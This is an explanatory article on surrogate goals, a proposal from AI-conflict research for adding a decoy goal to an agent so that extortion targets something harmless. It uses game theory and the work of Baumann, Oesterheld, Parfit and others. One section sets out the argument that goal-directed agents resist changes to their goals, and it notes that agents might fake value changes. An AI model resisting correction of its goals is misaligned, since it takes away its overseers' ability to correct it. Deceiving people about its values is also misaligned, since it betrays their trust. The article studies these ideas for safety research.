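# Surrogate goals: changing an agent's values to deflect threats

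## Threats and what makes them work

A surrogate goal is a goal that an agent adopts so that extortionists will threaten that goal instead of what the agent, or whoever it acts for, already cares about. The agent takes threats against the surrogate goal as seriously as any others, but losing it does no real damage by the standards of the agent's original goals. The idea comes from research on conflict between AI systems. People cannot easily choose to care about something new, but the designers of an AI system might be able to build in the extra goal from the start.

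*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a commercial example. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice announces that unless Bob leaves the local market, she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Alice is the threatener, and Bob's agent, which must give in or refuse, is the target. The agent is also Bob's representative, and Bob is its principal, the person whose interests are at stake. If the agent refuses and Alice keeps her word, she loses $100, Bob's business suffers and nobody gains anything. A surrogate goal would make the agent object to Alice burning $100 in cash as much as it objects to the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of driving Bob out of the market, and Bob would not be harmed if she carried out the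 threat.

Whether Alice would go along with this depends on why her original threat had any force even though carrying it out would have cost her $100 and gained her nothing.

### Threats, warnings and trades

A threat here is an announcement that one party will do something harmful, which it would not otherwise do, unless the other pays or complies. This is also called extortion.

The condition "which one would not otherwise do" separates threats from warnings. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) illustrates the difference with a householder and a trespasser. A householder who says he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway if the trespasser stayed. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would much rather not. A warning conveys true information about what the speaker has reason to do, and both sides may welcome it.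 A threatener has no such reason to act, before or after the event, and gains from the threat only if she never has to carry it out.

Trade is harder to separate from threats, because the two have the same logical form. "I will do this if and only if you do that" fits both a robbery and a sale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion distinguishes them by a baseline, the situation the other person would have been in without the proposal. A robber proposes to hurt a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables. She would normally keep them and come to no harm, so the proposal leaves her worse off than the baseline and is a threat. A salesman proposes to withhold a holiday unless a customer pays. The customer would not normally get a free holiday, so he loses nothing by declining, and the proposal is an offer. "Your money or your life" is a threat when a robber says it,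 but the same proposal can be an offer when a pharmaceutical company is selling a drug to someone who would otherwise die.

Whether something counts as trade or extortion then depends largely on the choice of baseline, and people disagree about baselines. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes extortion feasible, suggests that one possible baseline is what an agent would have done if it were just maximising its own utility. Relative to this baseline, trade makes both sides better off, while extortion is a threat to make the other side worse off. But a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency then counts as extortion, at least of egoists who would otherwise not have helped, even though most people are happy to have such a law. A call to strike is also hard to classify, because the union and the management may each believe that the other was the first to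 depart from the normal state of affairs.

As a rough test that gets most cases right, a proposal counts as a threat if the target would benefit from everybody knowing that it never responds to such proposals. The passer-by would benefit, since robbers would have no reason to approach her, but the customer would not, since salesmen would stop offering him holidays he might have wanted. The test does not settle the disputed cases, which is a problem for some versions of the surrogate-goal idea because they require a machine that can recognise threats. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, calls separating threats from positive-sum trade "quite difficult" and suspects that threat detection may be a critical problem in its own right.

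### Three terms from game theory

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It describes each player by a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. In the simplest kind of utility function, only the order of the numbers matters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains. The threat game below needs one in which their sizes matter too, because the target has to weigh a small chance of a large loss against a small loss that is certain.

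A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation that the others' choices might produce. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player could do better by changing its own while the others keep theirs.

A threat is credible to the extent that the target has reason to believe the threatener would carry it out after a refusal. Credibility depends on the target's beliefs, so a target may find a bluff credible or doubt a sincere threat.

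### A threat game in two moves

Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, reduces extortion to two decisions. First the target gives in or refuses. If it refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat or drops it. R is the size of the demand. If the threat is carried out, T is the harm to the target and C is the loss to the threatener.

| What happens | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
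|---|---|---|
| Target gives in | −R | R |
| Target refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −T | −C |
| Target refuses, threatener drops the threat | 0 | 0 |

Baumann assumes that T > R > 0, so the target would rather give in than have the threat carried out. He also assumes that T > C.

Suppose first that both players know all these numbers and that C is positive. We can solve the game by working backward from the last move. If the target refuses, the threatener loses C by carrying out the threat and nothing by dropping it, so she drops it. The target can predict this, so it refuses, and both players end up with zero. The size of T doesn't matter, even if Alice threatens to ruin Bob completely, because she considers only her own losses when deciding whether to carry out the threat.

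The game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the threatener plans to carry out the threat after any refusal and the target gives in. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because the target would lose by refusing and the threatener never has to act on her plan. But this equilibrium depends on a plan that the threatener would abandon if the target refused. Game theorists therefore require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the strategies must also be an equilibrium from every later point in the game. Only the first solution meets this stricter condition, and in that solution the threatener would not carry out her threat.

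Extortion still happens, so real threateners must have some way around the argument. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, starts from the same "built-in implausibility" of threats and lists four ways to overcome it. The threatener can bind herself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that she loses if she backs down, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for her to do, or appear irrational, which is easiest for people who really are irrational.

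Schelling gives examples of the first two. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves it to the other driver to prevent the crash. A threatener can also delegate to an agent whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who suffers none of the other consequences. Or she can break one large threat into a series of small ones and use the first few to show that she means it.

The target can use the same tricks. It can commit first to refusing, or make itself impossible to reach, since a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom from relatives he cannot talk to. But if the threatener does not believe the target will refuse, and commits to carrying out the threat anyway, both sides lose.

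### How uncertainty revives the threat

Baumann's approach is close to Ellsberg's third. He replaces the fixed cost −C with a number θ (theta), which the threatener knows and the target does not. The threatener will carry out the threat if θ is zero or more and drop it if θ is negative, since carrying it out would then hurt her. Reputation is the obvious reason θ might be positive. A member of the mafia may gain respect by following through, and a threatener who expects to make more threats benefits from being believed next time.

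A threatener with a positive θ has an incentive to act, but that incentive exists only because she made the threat, so she is doing more than giving a warning. Alice would never have thought of buying those advertisements if she had not staked her reputation on it. Schelling likewise holds that the commitment changes the threatener's incentives, and that telling the other side about it afterwards amounts to a warning.

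Let P be the probability, as the target sees it, that θ is zero or more, in other words that the threatener would go through with it. Refusing then costs the target T with probability P and nothing otherwise, an expected loss of P·T. Giving in costs R for certain. So the target gives in when

R < P·T

and refuses when P·T is smaller than R.

If a threatener demands 10 and threatens a harm of 100, the target gives in when it thinks the chance that the threatener is serious is above 10%. At 30%, refusing loses 30 on average, so giving up 10 is better. At 5%, refusing loses only 5 on average, so the target refuses, and in one case out of twenty it loses the full 100.

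That last case matters most because the worst outcome in the game happened without either side miscalculating or losing its temper. The target was right to refuse given what it knew, and the threatener was right to go ahead because it was one of the few with a positive θ. Greater intelligence on either side would not obviously have prevented this outcome, as long as the threatener's costs stayed private.

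The inequality also shows why threats tend to be large. If the threatened harm rises from 100 to 1,000, a demand of 10 succeeds at any P above 1%, so even a threat that isn't very credible can work. But Schelling points out that a threat can be so large that the target stops believing it. A larger demand also requires a more credible threat. If the threatened harm is 100, a demand of 40 succeeds only if P exceeds 40%.

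The model leaves out a good deal. For example, it assumes that a bluffer whose bluff fails loses nothing and could try again. *Factors of extortion scenarios* addresses some of the other omissions with a more concrete example. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000. The ratio of demand to harm is the same as before, so on the simple calculation Bob should pay once he thinks it more than 10% likely that she would press the button. But if other people hear that Bob pays, some of them will make similar threats. Suppose that giving in would lead to one further demand of the same size, which he would also meet. Giving in would then cost him $2,000, and the threshold would rise to 20%. This is the usual argument for governments refusing to pay ransoms, and it rests on consequences more than principle.

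Now suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Pressing her button now costs Alice $2,500, five times as much as before, for the same possible gain of $1,000. The prospect of retaliation makes her much less likely to press it, but if she does, Bob loses $11,000 instead of $10,000 (the essay lets him go into debt).

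### The ransom and the damage

Extortion can hurt the target whether it pays the ransom or refuses and suffers the threatened harm. In the worked example, paying the ransom transfers 10 from the target to the threatener, so the sum of their payoffs is unchanged. Carrying out the threat lowers the target's payoff by 100, and it also lowers the threatener's payoff unless she has some private reason to want it done. Ransoms do further harm by making extortionists richer and encouraging others.

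Surrogate goals protect only against the harm from threats that are carried out. Baumann says that an agent with a surrogate goal might still hand over resources, and that ideally it would respond to threats just as it did before. In Oesterheld and Riché's example, Alice likewise keeps her chance of driving Bob out of the market. With the numbers above, a surrogate goal that worked perfectly would not reduce the target's loss at P = 30%, because the target gives in either way. At P = 5%, it would prevent the entire expected loss of 5.

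The average saving is only 5, but Baumann is concerned with cases where T is enormous. He imagines an AI system that controls important economic resources and has learned what humans value. Another AI system might try to get those resources by threatening whatever violates human preferences most effectively, such as killing people. He counts such threats among the agential s-risks, which are risks of vast suffering that an agent causes on purpose. Someone who worries mainly about such outcomes could tolerate paying ransoms as often as before if it meant never again suffering an executed threat. Baumann says the ransom problem would still need its own solution, which could be combined with a surrogate goal.

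### Where the idea came from

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016 while he was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with s-risks, according to the Center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann's 2017 post was the first published account and coined the name. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky independently came to a similar idea in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), while looking for ways to keep an AI from producing outcomes worse than extinction. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later formalized the idea under the more general name of safe Pareto improvements, in a short conference paper in 2021 and a journal article in 2022.

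## Why agents keep their goals, and the strategic exceptions

Adopting a surrogate goal changes what an agent wants, and a well-known argument holds that goal-directed agents will normally refuse such changes. Suppose a robot wants only to play chess, and someone tries to make it care about checkers too. The robot will resist because it can judge the change only by its current goal, and a robot that also likes checkers will play less chess. The example comes from Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a text on the website of the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro.

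Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this tendency goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if its future self still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent them from changing. The argument covers only final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. A robot that wants to win at chess should still drop an opening once it learns that the opening loses. An agent has this reason to keep its final goals even if it isn't fond of them, because keeping a goal is a good way to achieve it.

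Bostrom thinks that keeping its goals matters even more to a software agent than survival does. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears if another with the same goals carries on, but a surviving copy with different goals is no use to it.

### When a change pays by the old goals

Bostrom and Omohundro both allow exceptions, two of which don't involve other agents. An agent may have goals about its own goals, like a person who wants to become more compassionate. An agent may also have a reason to delete part of its goals if that part takes up more memory and computing time than its usefulness justifies, because situations where it matters almost never come up.

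The other exceptions depend on how others react. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, describes an agent that adds a desire for revenge to its utility function, even though taking revenge would set back its other goals. It then shows the new function to an opponent, who may decide not to attack if he believes it. Bostrom describes an agent whose potential partners may refuse to deal with it unless they can trust it, so it adopts keeping its word as a final goal and lets them verify this. He adds that others may simply care what goals an agent has, which can give it a reason to adopt the goals they prefer. Self-Aware Systems describes a very poor system that accepts payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

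Becoming vengeful can serve an agent's current goals even when taking revenge never would. The benefit comes from what others expect the agent to do, and they expect it to act on the goals it has. Suppose an agent cares only about its money. A robber could take 100 from it, and hunting him down afterwards would cost another 30 and recover nothing. The agent would therefore never hunt him down, and a robber who can read its goals knows he is safe. If the agent comes to value punishing robbers at more than 30, the robber stays away, and the agent keeps its 100 without having to spend the 30.

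This only works if others can see the change and respond to it. If the robber cannot see it, the agent loses the 100 anyway and then spends 30 more on revenge. An agent so powerful that it doesn't need to care how others treat it gains nothing from the change. The agent would do even better by faking the change, so others have good reason to doubt it. Omohundro notes that the agent must reveal its new utility function in a way that the opponent finds believable.

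### Parfit's robbery

The idea that people can benefit from changing their own preferences appeared in philosophy and economics long before anyone applied it to AI. Schelling's 1960 work on commitment showed that people can gain by limiting their own freedom to respond sensibly. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) illustrated this with a case he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery".

A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to start shooting his children one by one unless the man opens his safe and hands over his gold within five minutes. The police are at least fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family, because they could describe his car. If he refuses, the robber will probably kill one child to prove that he is serious. The man drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He tells the robber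 that he loves his children and therefore wants him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out that he is in agony and asks him to continue.

The robber can now do nothing that would make the man open the safe. The robber also has less reason to kill him, since a man on this drug is unlikely to write down the number of the robber's car. The man might hurt his children himself before the drug wears off, but he has no gun, so Parfit considers this a much smaller risk. Taking the drug was rational, although much of what the man does under its influence is not.

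Parfit also considers a more permanent change. He imagines "transparent" people, who cannot deceive one another. One of them becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when this hurts him too. He lives on a desert island with one other person and has a bomb that would blow up the island. By threatening to set it off, he makes the other person his slave. The slave's best way out is to become a threat-ignorer, who never gives in to threats. Since the bomber can see this, he knows that a further threat would fail and that he would then blow himself up, so he stops making threats.

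Then one day the bomber forgets and repeats his usual threat to get a coconut. The slave ignores it, and they both die. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become a threat-ignorer, because the chance of such an accident was small and his life was wretched. But he thinks it was irrational for the slave to ignore this threat and die over a coconut.

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that it can be rational both to change one's preferences and to act on the new ones. He considers a nuclear power that wants as little harm as possible. An enemy will attack unless the country really intends to retaliate, but retaliating after an attack would only kill more people. MacIntosh proposes that the country change its preferences beforehand, so that after an attack it would prefer retaliation to limiting the harm. Retaliation would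 then be rational, because a rational agent acts on the preferences it has at the time.

One objection is that the country adopted the new preference only to deter an attack, so it should drop the preference once deterrence has failed. MacIntosh replies that the reason for acquiring a preference is different from the thing preferred. The country acquired the preference as a means of deterrence, but it now wants retaliation for its own sake and has no reason to stop wanting it. If the country were going to drop the preference, the enemy could foresee this and would attack.

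MacIntosh and Parfit disagree about whether to call it rational to retaliate after deterrence fails, but they agree that an agent whose values have really changed would do it. By the standards the agent started with, this act is terrible. To reduce the harm, MacIntosh suggests that a country should want to retaliate only against attackers it could have deterred. Some attackers may be impossible to deter, whatever the victim prefers, so the country loses no deterrence by excluding them.

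### When both sides change their preferences

In Parfit's and MacIntosh's cases, whoever changes does so to protect himself from the other side or to exploit it. The economist Amartya Sen's 1974 essay *Choice, Orderings and Morality* had already looked at how both sides could gain if their preferences were different, and MacIntosh credits it with an early version of his own idea. Sen started from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Two ordinary players defect and get 1 each.

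If both players switch to what Sen called assurance-game preferences, each prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. If each then expects the other to cooperate, both do, and each gets 3, which is a better result even by their original preferences.

In *A General Game-Theoretic Model of Preference Adaptations in Problematic Social Situations*, Raub (1990) models players who choose their own preferences. He shows that, for any number of players and under fairly general conditions, it is an ε-equilibrium for everyone to choose a generalized form of Sen's assurance preferences. In an ε-equilibrium, no player could gain more than a small amount, ε, by choosing differently.

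The two-player game illustrates why, assuming the players can see each other's preferences. A player who keeps ordinary preferences will defect. An opponent with assurance preferences expects this and defects too, so the ordinary player gets 1 instead of the 4 he hoped for. Someone who cooperated unconditionally would get 0 against the ordinary player. A player with assurance preferences avoids being exploited because he cooperates only when he expects the other player to cooperate. But this also means that two assurance players who each expect the other to defect will both defect.

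People who can't change their own preferences can sometimes get the same effect by appointing someone with different preferences. Economists call this strategic delegation. Schelling's threatener did it by delegating to an agent whose salary depended on carrying out the threat. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd studied owners of competing firms who pay their managers for sales as well as profit. A simple example shows their main result.

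Firms A and B sell the same product. The price is 100 minus the total number of units they sell, and each unit costs 40 to make. Each firm's manager decides how much to sell and can see how the other manager is paid. A bonus for sales makes a manager behave as though units cost less than 40 to make.

| How the managers behave | A sells | B sells | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
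| Both maximise profit | 20 | 20 | 60 | 400 | 400 |
| A's treats the unit cost as 25, B's maximises profit | 30 | 15 | 55 | 450 | 225 |
| Both treat the unit cost as 28 | 24 | 24 | 52 | 288 | 288 |

In the second row, A's owner earns more profit by hiring a manager who isn't trying to maximise it. B's manager sees that A's manager will sell 30 and cuts back to 15. A profit-maximising manager could not have achieved this by announcing that he would sell 30, because once B had cut back to 15, he would earn more by selling only 22.5. B's manager would know this and would not believe him.

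The plan fails if B's manager doesn't know about the bonus, because he goes on selling 20. A's manager sells 27.5, the price falls to 52.50, and A's profit drops to about 344, less than the 400 it would have earned without the bonus.

But B's owner can do the same. In equilibrium, both owners set the bonuses in the last row, and each earns 288 instead of 400. Neither gains by going back to rewarding only profit alone, since that owner would earn just 256. Sen's players both gained by changing their preferences, but here both owners lose, even though each has made the best choice given what the other did.

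Whether being tougher helps depends on how the other side responds. Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete by setting prices for similar but not identical products, owners want *less* aggressive managers. A manager who keeps his price high encourages his rival to do the same, and both firms earn more.

Most economic research on delegation studies how to control agents who have their own interests. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, assume instead that representatives faithfully pursue whatever utility function they receive, so principals can choose to give them one that differs from the principals' own. In these terms, a surrogate goal is a kind of strategic delegation that aims to make conflict less destructive, whereas Fershtman and Judd's owners were trying to win a bigger share of the market.

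### Hardening and capping

Besides redirecting threats to a surrogate goal, an agent could change its goals so that threats no longer work on it, or so that very large threats work no better than moderate ones.

Parfit's threat-ignorer is an example of hardening. In the threat game of the previous section, the target gives in when the demand R is smaller than P·T, the probability that the threatener is serious times the harm she threatens. A hardened agent also hates giving in for its own sake. If it counts this as an extra loss H, it gives in only when

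R + H < P·T

If the demand is 10, the threatened harm is 100, and the chance P that the threat is carried out is 30%, an ordinary agent gives in, because 10 is less than the expected loss of 30. If the agent's values change to add a penalty H of 50 for giving in, then giving in counts as a loss of 60, and the agent refuses. A taste for revenge is another kind of hardening. It doesn't change H, but it lowers P by giving the threatener something to lose if she carries out the threat.

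The case for hardening is strong if threateners believe the agent has hardened, because they then have no reason to make threats. The agent neither pays ransoms nor suffers the threatened harm, whereas a surrogate goal prevents only the harm. Parfit thinks that if everyone were transparent, each person would probably do best as a threat-ignorer who could also be trusted to keep promises. AI systems that could inspect each other's goals might be nearly that transparent.

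But if a threatener doesn't believe the agent will refuse, or can't change course, like some of MacIntosh's attackers, the agent refuses and loses the full 100 by its original standards. It might also refuse offers that weren't threats, because threats are hard to distinguish from trade.

Evolutionary models often use what DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, call the indirect approach. Agents act on their subjective preferences, but natural selection depends on how well they actually do, and it can favour preferences for something other than one's own success. Vengeful preferences are useful to a group because they keep others friendly. But Friedman and Singh point out that punishing people harms the avenger, so slightly less vengeful individuals should do better and gradually replace the others. A designer could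 build revenge into an AI system and keep it there, but would also be tempted to let other systems do the punishing.

Baumann calls changes like these threatener-hostile because they make threats less profitable. He worries that threateners might punish agents for making them, in order to discourage others. The punishment would have to target the agent's original goal, because that is what the agent cares about while deciding whether to change. Suppose an extortionist expects to collect 10 a year from a target for ten years. Hardening would save the target 100. But if the extortionist has announced that she will do 300 worth of harm to anyone who hardens, and the target thinks there is a 50% chance she means it, the expected harm from hardening is 150, more than the 100 it would save.

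Parfit's island story depends on the same point. The slave can free himself by changing only because the bomber "foolishly" never threatened to disregard such a change. If the bomber had convincingly said in advance that he would keep making and carrying out his threats whatever the slave became, the slave would have gained nothing by changing.

Baumann accepts that this argument isn't conclusive and that hardening might turn out to be valuable. Punishment hurts the extortionist too, and it doesn't bring back the payments from a target that has already hardened. It makes most sense for an extortionist who has many other targets and wants them to notice. Hardening is much safer against a stranger who makes one threat and disappears. It also helps to harden before the extortionist has announced any punishment, so both sides have a reason to hurry.

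A more modest change, which Baumann credits to the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, keeps threats smaller by putting a lower limit on the agent's utility function. Once an outcome is bad enough to reach the limit, the agent treats anything worse as equally bad. Suppose a stranger demands 10 and claims that he can otherwise do a trillion units of harm. An agent without a cap should pay if it thinks the chance that he is telling the truth is above one in a hundred billion. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. If the agent caps its losses at 1,000, it pays only when the probability is above 1%. Threateners also have no reason to prepare anything worse than 1,000, because the extra harm would put no more pressure on the agent.

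A cap does nothing about threats below it, and lowering it makes the agent ignore more differences between large losses. An agent that caps its losses at 1,000 would spend nothing to reduce earthquake damage from 5,000 to 2,000, even though the people it works for care a great deal about the difference. If someone carries out a larger threat anyway, those people suffer the full harm. Baumann's worry about punishment also applies to a cap, because it makes the largest threats less profitable.

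Threateners have no reason to punish an agent for adopting a surrogate goal if it leaves threats exactly as profitable as before. Baumann therefore suggests that an agent might adopt a surrogate goal first and consider hardening only afterwards, so that threateners who punish it for hardening would target the surrogate goal.

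## How an added goal redirects a threat

Baumann's 2017 post explains surrogate goals through an agent called Alice, who wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive. This time Alice is the target. The threatener is Bob, who tells her that he will kill her unless she gives him money. Alice starts with a utility function U and changes it to

U' = U + V

where V is a strong aversion to something she never cared about before, the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If Bob knows about the change, he can tell Alice that he will make such a sphere unless she pays. Ideally she responds just as she would have responded to the death threat, so she pays as often as before. If she refuses and Bob goes ahead, the world contains one more platinum sphere and Alice is still alive.

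Alice adds V to U, so she still cares about her life. If Bob has never heard about the sphere, or thinks it is a ruse, he threatens to kill her and she reacts as she would have without the surrogate goal. The goal doesn't help her then, but it leaves her no worse off. This is why Baumann, replying to a comment on his post, leans towards adding a goal instead of replacing an old one.

Human examples are hard to find. Baumann suggests that people who react strongly to the burning of a flag or a holy book may have something like a surrogate goal, which stands in for the success of their country or religion. He admits that the comparison is debatable and that nobody seems to have chosen these feelings.

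### The sphere in the threat game

This example uses the threat game from the first section, with a demand R of 10 and a threatened harm T of 100. It assumes that V makes the sphere exactly as bad for Alice as her own death, and that Bob would lose exactly as much by making the sphere as by killing her. His payoff from carrying out either threat is then the same number θ, which only he knows. Each result for Alice has two scores: U', which determines what she does, and U, which measures how well she does by her original standards.

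| What happens | Alice's payoff by U' | Alice's payoff by U | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice pays | −10 | −10 | 10 |
| Alice refuses, Bob kills her | −100 | −100 | θ |
| Alice refuses, Bob makes the sphere | −100 | 0 | θ |
| Alice refuses, Bob drops the threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice decides by the U' column, where the two threats have the same payoffs. She pays when she thinks the chance P that Bob is serious is above 10%, whichever threat he makes. Bob therefore collects as often as before and has as much reason as before to carry out his threat if she refuses. The payoffs by U differ only when Bob carries out his threat. Alice then loses nothing if the threat was against the sphere, instead of 100.

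The result depends on how much weight V has. At P = 30%, Alice would pay up to 30 to avoid being killed. If she minded the sphere only half as much as death, Bob could get at most 15 by threatening to make it, so he would keep threatening her life. If she minded it one and a half times as much as death, he could get 45, so he would switch to threatening to make the sphere, but Alice would pay more than before the change.

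Even if Alice gives both goals equal weight, Bob is indifferent between the two threats and might still threaten her life. One remedy that Oesterheld and colleagues mention is to make the agent less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. This can backfire if a threatener overlooks the surrogate goal. Suppose Alice now pays to save her life only when P is above 15%. Bob overlooks her surrogate goal and threatens to kill her, and she puts P at 12%. She would have paid the 10 before, but now she refuses and accepts a 12% chance of death, an expected loss of 12.

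The alternative is to make the surrogate goal a slightly better target. The Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between AI systems describes the surrogate goal as an extra option for the threatener, slightly easier to carry out than the old threat. The target gives in to both equally often, so the new option is never worse for the threatener and is better whenever he has to carry out the threat. A small increase in V would also work. If the sphere counts as 101 instead of 100, the most Bob can demand at P = 30% rises from 30 to 30.30. Baumann says in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this concession can be as small as the target likes if neither side has private information, but must be larger otherwise.

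Alice could instead pay Bob a fixed sum to leave her alone. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that she would have to work out how much he could otherwise have extorted, and whether he would have threatened her at all. With a surrogate goal, she doesn't need to know how strong Bob's position is.

### Staying out of the way

Like the chess robot that also likes checkers, Alice could waste effort on her new goal. If she had chosen an aversion to all platinum jewellery, she would spend her money buying up rings and melting them down, even if nobody ever threatened her.

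This is why Baumann's example is so specific. Platinum spheres 42.82 cm across almost never occur, so Alice can ignore them and pursue her other goals. He suggests it might be safer to narrow the description further, for example by requiring a certain temperature or a complicated irregular shape.

Even a rare surrogate can divert some of an agent's resources. If Alice thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will make the sphere for reasons unrelated to her, her expected loss under U' is 1, and she would sacrifice up to that much utility to prevent it. One commenter on Baumann's post nevertheless prefers a surrogate that occasionally happens naturally and is easy to prevent, because an agent whose surrogate goal only comes up in threats has a reason to get rid of it. An agent that never acts on its surrogate goal may also have trouble convincing others that it has one.

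### Threats against both goals at once

If Alice's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could threaten both goals at once by threatening to kill her. Baumann therefore wants the surrogate goal to be as independent of the original goals as possible, so that Bob can harm one without harming the other.

Bob can still combine the two threats by telling Alice that he will kill her and make the sphere unless she pays. At P = 30%, the combined harm of 200 lets him demand up to 60, twice as much as with either threat alone, and Alice's life is at risk again. Giving V more weight does not rule this out. If Alice counted the sphere as a loss of 1,000, adding her death would still raise the total to 1,100, and Bob might want to make the largest threat he can.

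Baumann suggests a surrogate goal that can grow with the stakes. For example, Alice's aversion could increase with the size of the sphere, without limit. If Bob wants 10 but P is only 6%, he needs to threaten a harm of more than 167. If Alice objects only to one particular sphere, which she counts as a harm of 100, he has to threaten her life as well. If she objects more to larger spheres, he can threaten to make a bigger one instead. He has reason to do so when getting the extra platinum would be easier for him than murder, but if murder is easy for him, he may still add the threat to her life.

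An unlimited scale can also make Bob more powerful. He can kill Alice only once, so at P = 5% that threat could never get him more than 5. If he can threaten a sphere that she counts as a loss of 1,000, he can demand up to 50 at the same P. An unlimited scale suits an AI system responsible for millions of people better than it suits Alice, because a threatener could already increase the real harm by threatening more people. Even then, the larger surrogate threats should be about as difficult to carry out as the larger real ones.

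### Threatener-neutrality

Baumann calls an amendment threatener-neutral if it makes threatening the agent neither more nor less profitable. An amendment that makes threats less profitable may provoke the punishment described in the previous section. If an amendment makes threats more profitable, he calls it threatener-friendly. He thinks most agents would lose from such an amendment, because threats tend to leave the two sides worse off in total.

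It is hard to say whether the platinum sphere meets this condition. Threatening to make a sphere is legal, unlike making a death threat, and this makes the sphere more attractive to Bob. But a solid platinum sphere of that size would weigh nearly 900 kilograms, and the metal would cost tens of millions of dollars, though Bob could melt it down and sell the platinum afterwards.

Whether a surrogate goal is threatener-friendly could also change over time. Baumann points out that better mining technology might make the sphere easier to produce, or other uses of platinum might leave too little for it. A platinum refinery could also make the sphere much more easily than a street gang, so the same surrogate goal might be threatener-friendly for the refinery and useless against the gang.

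*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) combines these considerations into one measure of how vulnerable a goal is to threats. The measure can include how much the target cares about the goal, the effort and resources needed to carry out a threat, and how third parties would punish the threatener. A surrogate goal could therefore be as vulnerable as the original overall while differing on individual factors. Because the sphere is legal, Alice could compensate by minding it somewhat less than death. But she would have to know how much the legal risk matters to Bob. If he is unsure how vulnerable the surrogate goal is, she may also have to make it noticeably more vulnerable than the original before he will threaten it instead.

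Since no single object is likely to match the original goal in all circumstances, Baumann proposes a "surrogate goal function", a rule that selects a suitable surrogate for each situation. The cash-burning example from the first section already works partly this way, because the agent minds the burning of $100 exactly as much as $100 worth of hostile advertisements. If advertisements become half as effective, the agent automatically minds both less.

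The match is less exact when carrying out a threat has costs beyond the money spent on it. If the advertisements might also lead to a lawsuit with an expected cost of $50, carrying out the real threat costs $150, which is $50 more than burning $100. To keep threats as profitable as before, the agent should then take the advertisements as seriously as burning $150.

A 2026 research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk defines a similar condition, concession equivalence, by how the target responds to threats. For any demand, the target should be as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against the original goal that would cost the threatener a little more to carry out. If the ratio of the two costs is 1.05, a threat to burn $100 works as well as a harmful threat that would cost $105. A higher ratio can compensate the threatener for the risk that the target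 is only pretending to care about the money.

Under this definition, the agent's preferences don't have to change as long as it reliably acts as if they had. Baumann says the same about updateless agents, which follow the policy they would have judged best before receiving their current information. If the best policy according to U is to take threats against the sphere seriously, an updateless agent will do so without adding V to its utility function.

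Baumann hopes that advanced AI systems could work out the details themselves, or that small errors would not matter much. He also imagines threateners explaining to their future targets what surrogate goals are and how best to set them up, presumably in return for slightly more favourable terms. The threateners would have a reason to do this if they preferred making spheres to killing people.

### Surrogate goals that switch on under threat

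Alice could instead dislike platinum spheres only when somebody makes one as the result of a threat. Baumann calls this a dormant modification. Alice doesn't mind if a sculptor happens to make a sphere of the right size, so she has no reason to spend money preventing that. A dormant surrogate goal therefore interferes less with her other goals.

But Alice now needs a way to recognise threats, which can be hard to separate from trade, as the first section described. Suppose a metal company has already agreed to make a platinum sphere 42.82 cm across for a museum, and it offers to cancel the contract if Alice pays it 10. The company would have made the sphere anyway, so by the definition used here this is an offer, and V should stay dormant and Alice should not pay.

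If Alice's threat detector mistakenly switches on V, she pays 10 to prevent something that was never going to hurt her. Other companies might then arrange to make spheres so they can offer to cancel them. They would also have a reason to pretend they were making the spheres only because of her.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If Bob makes a real threat to produce the sphere and Alice mistakes it for an offer, she refuses and he may carry it out. She loses nothing the first time, as measured by U. But Bob may conclude that she doesn't care about the sphere, and next time he may threaten to kill her.

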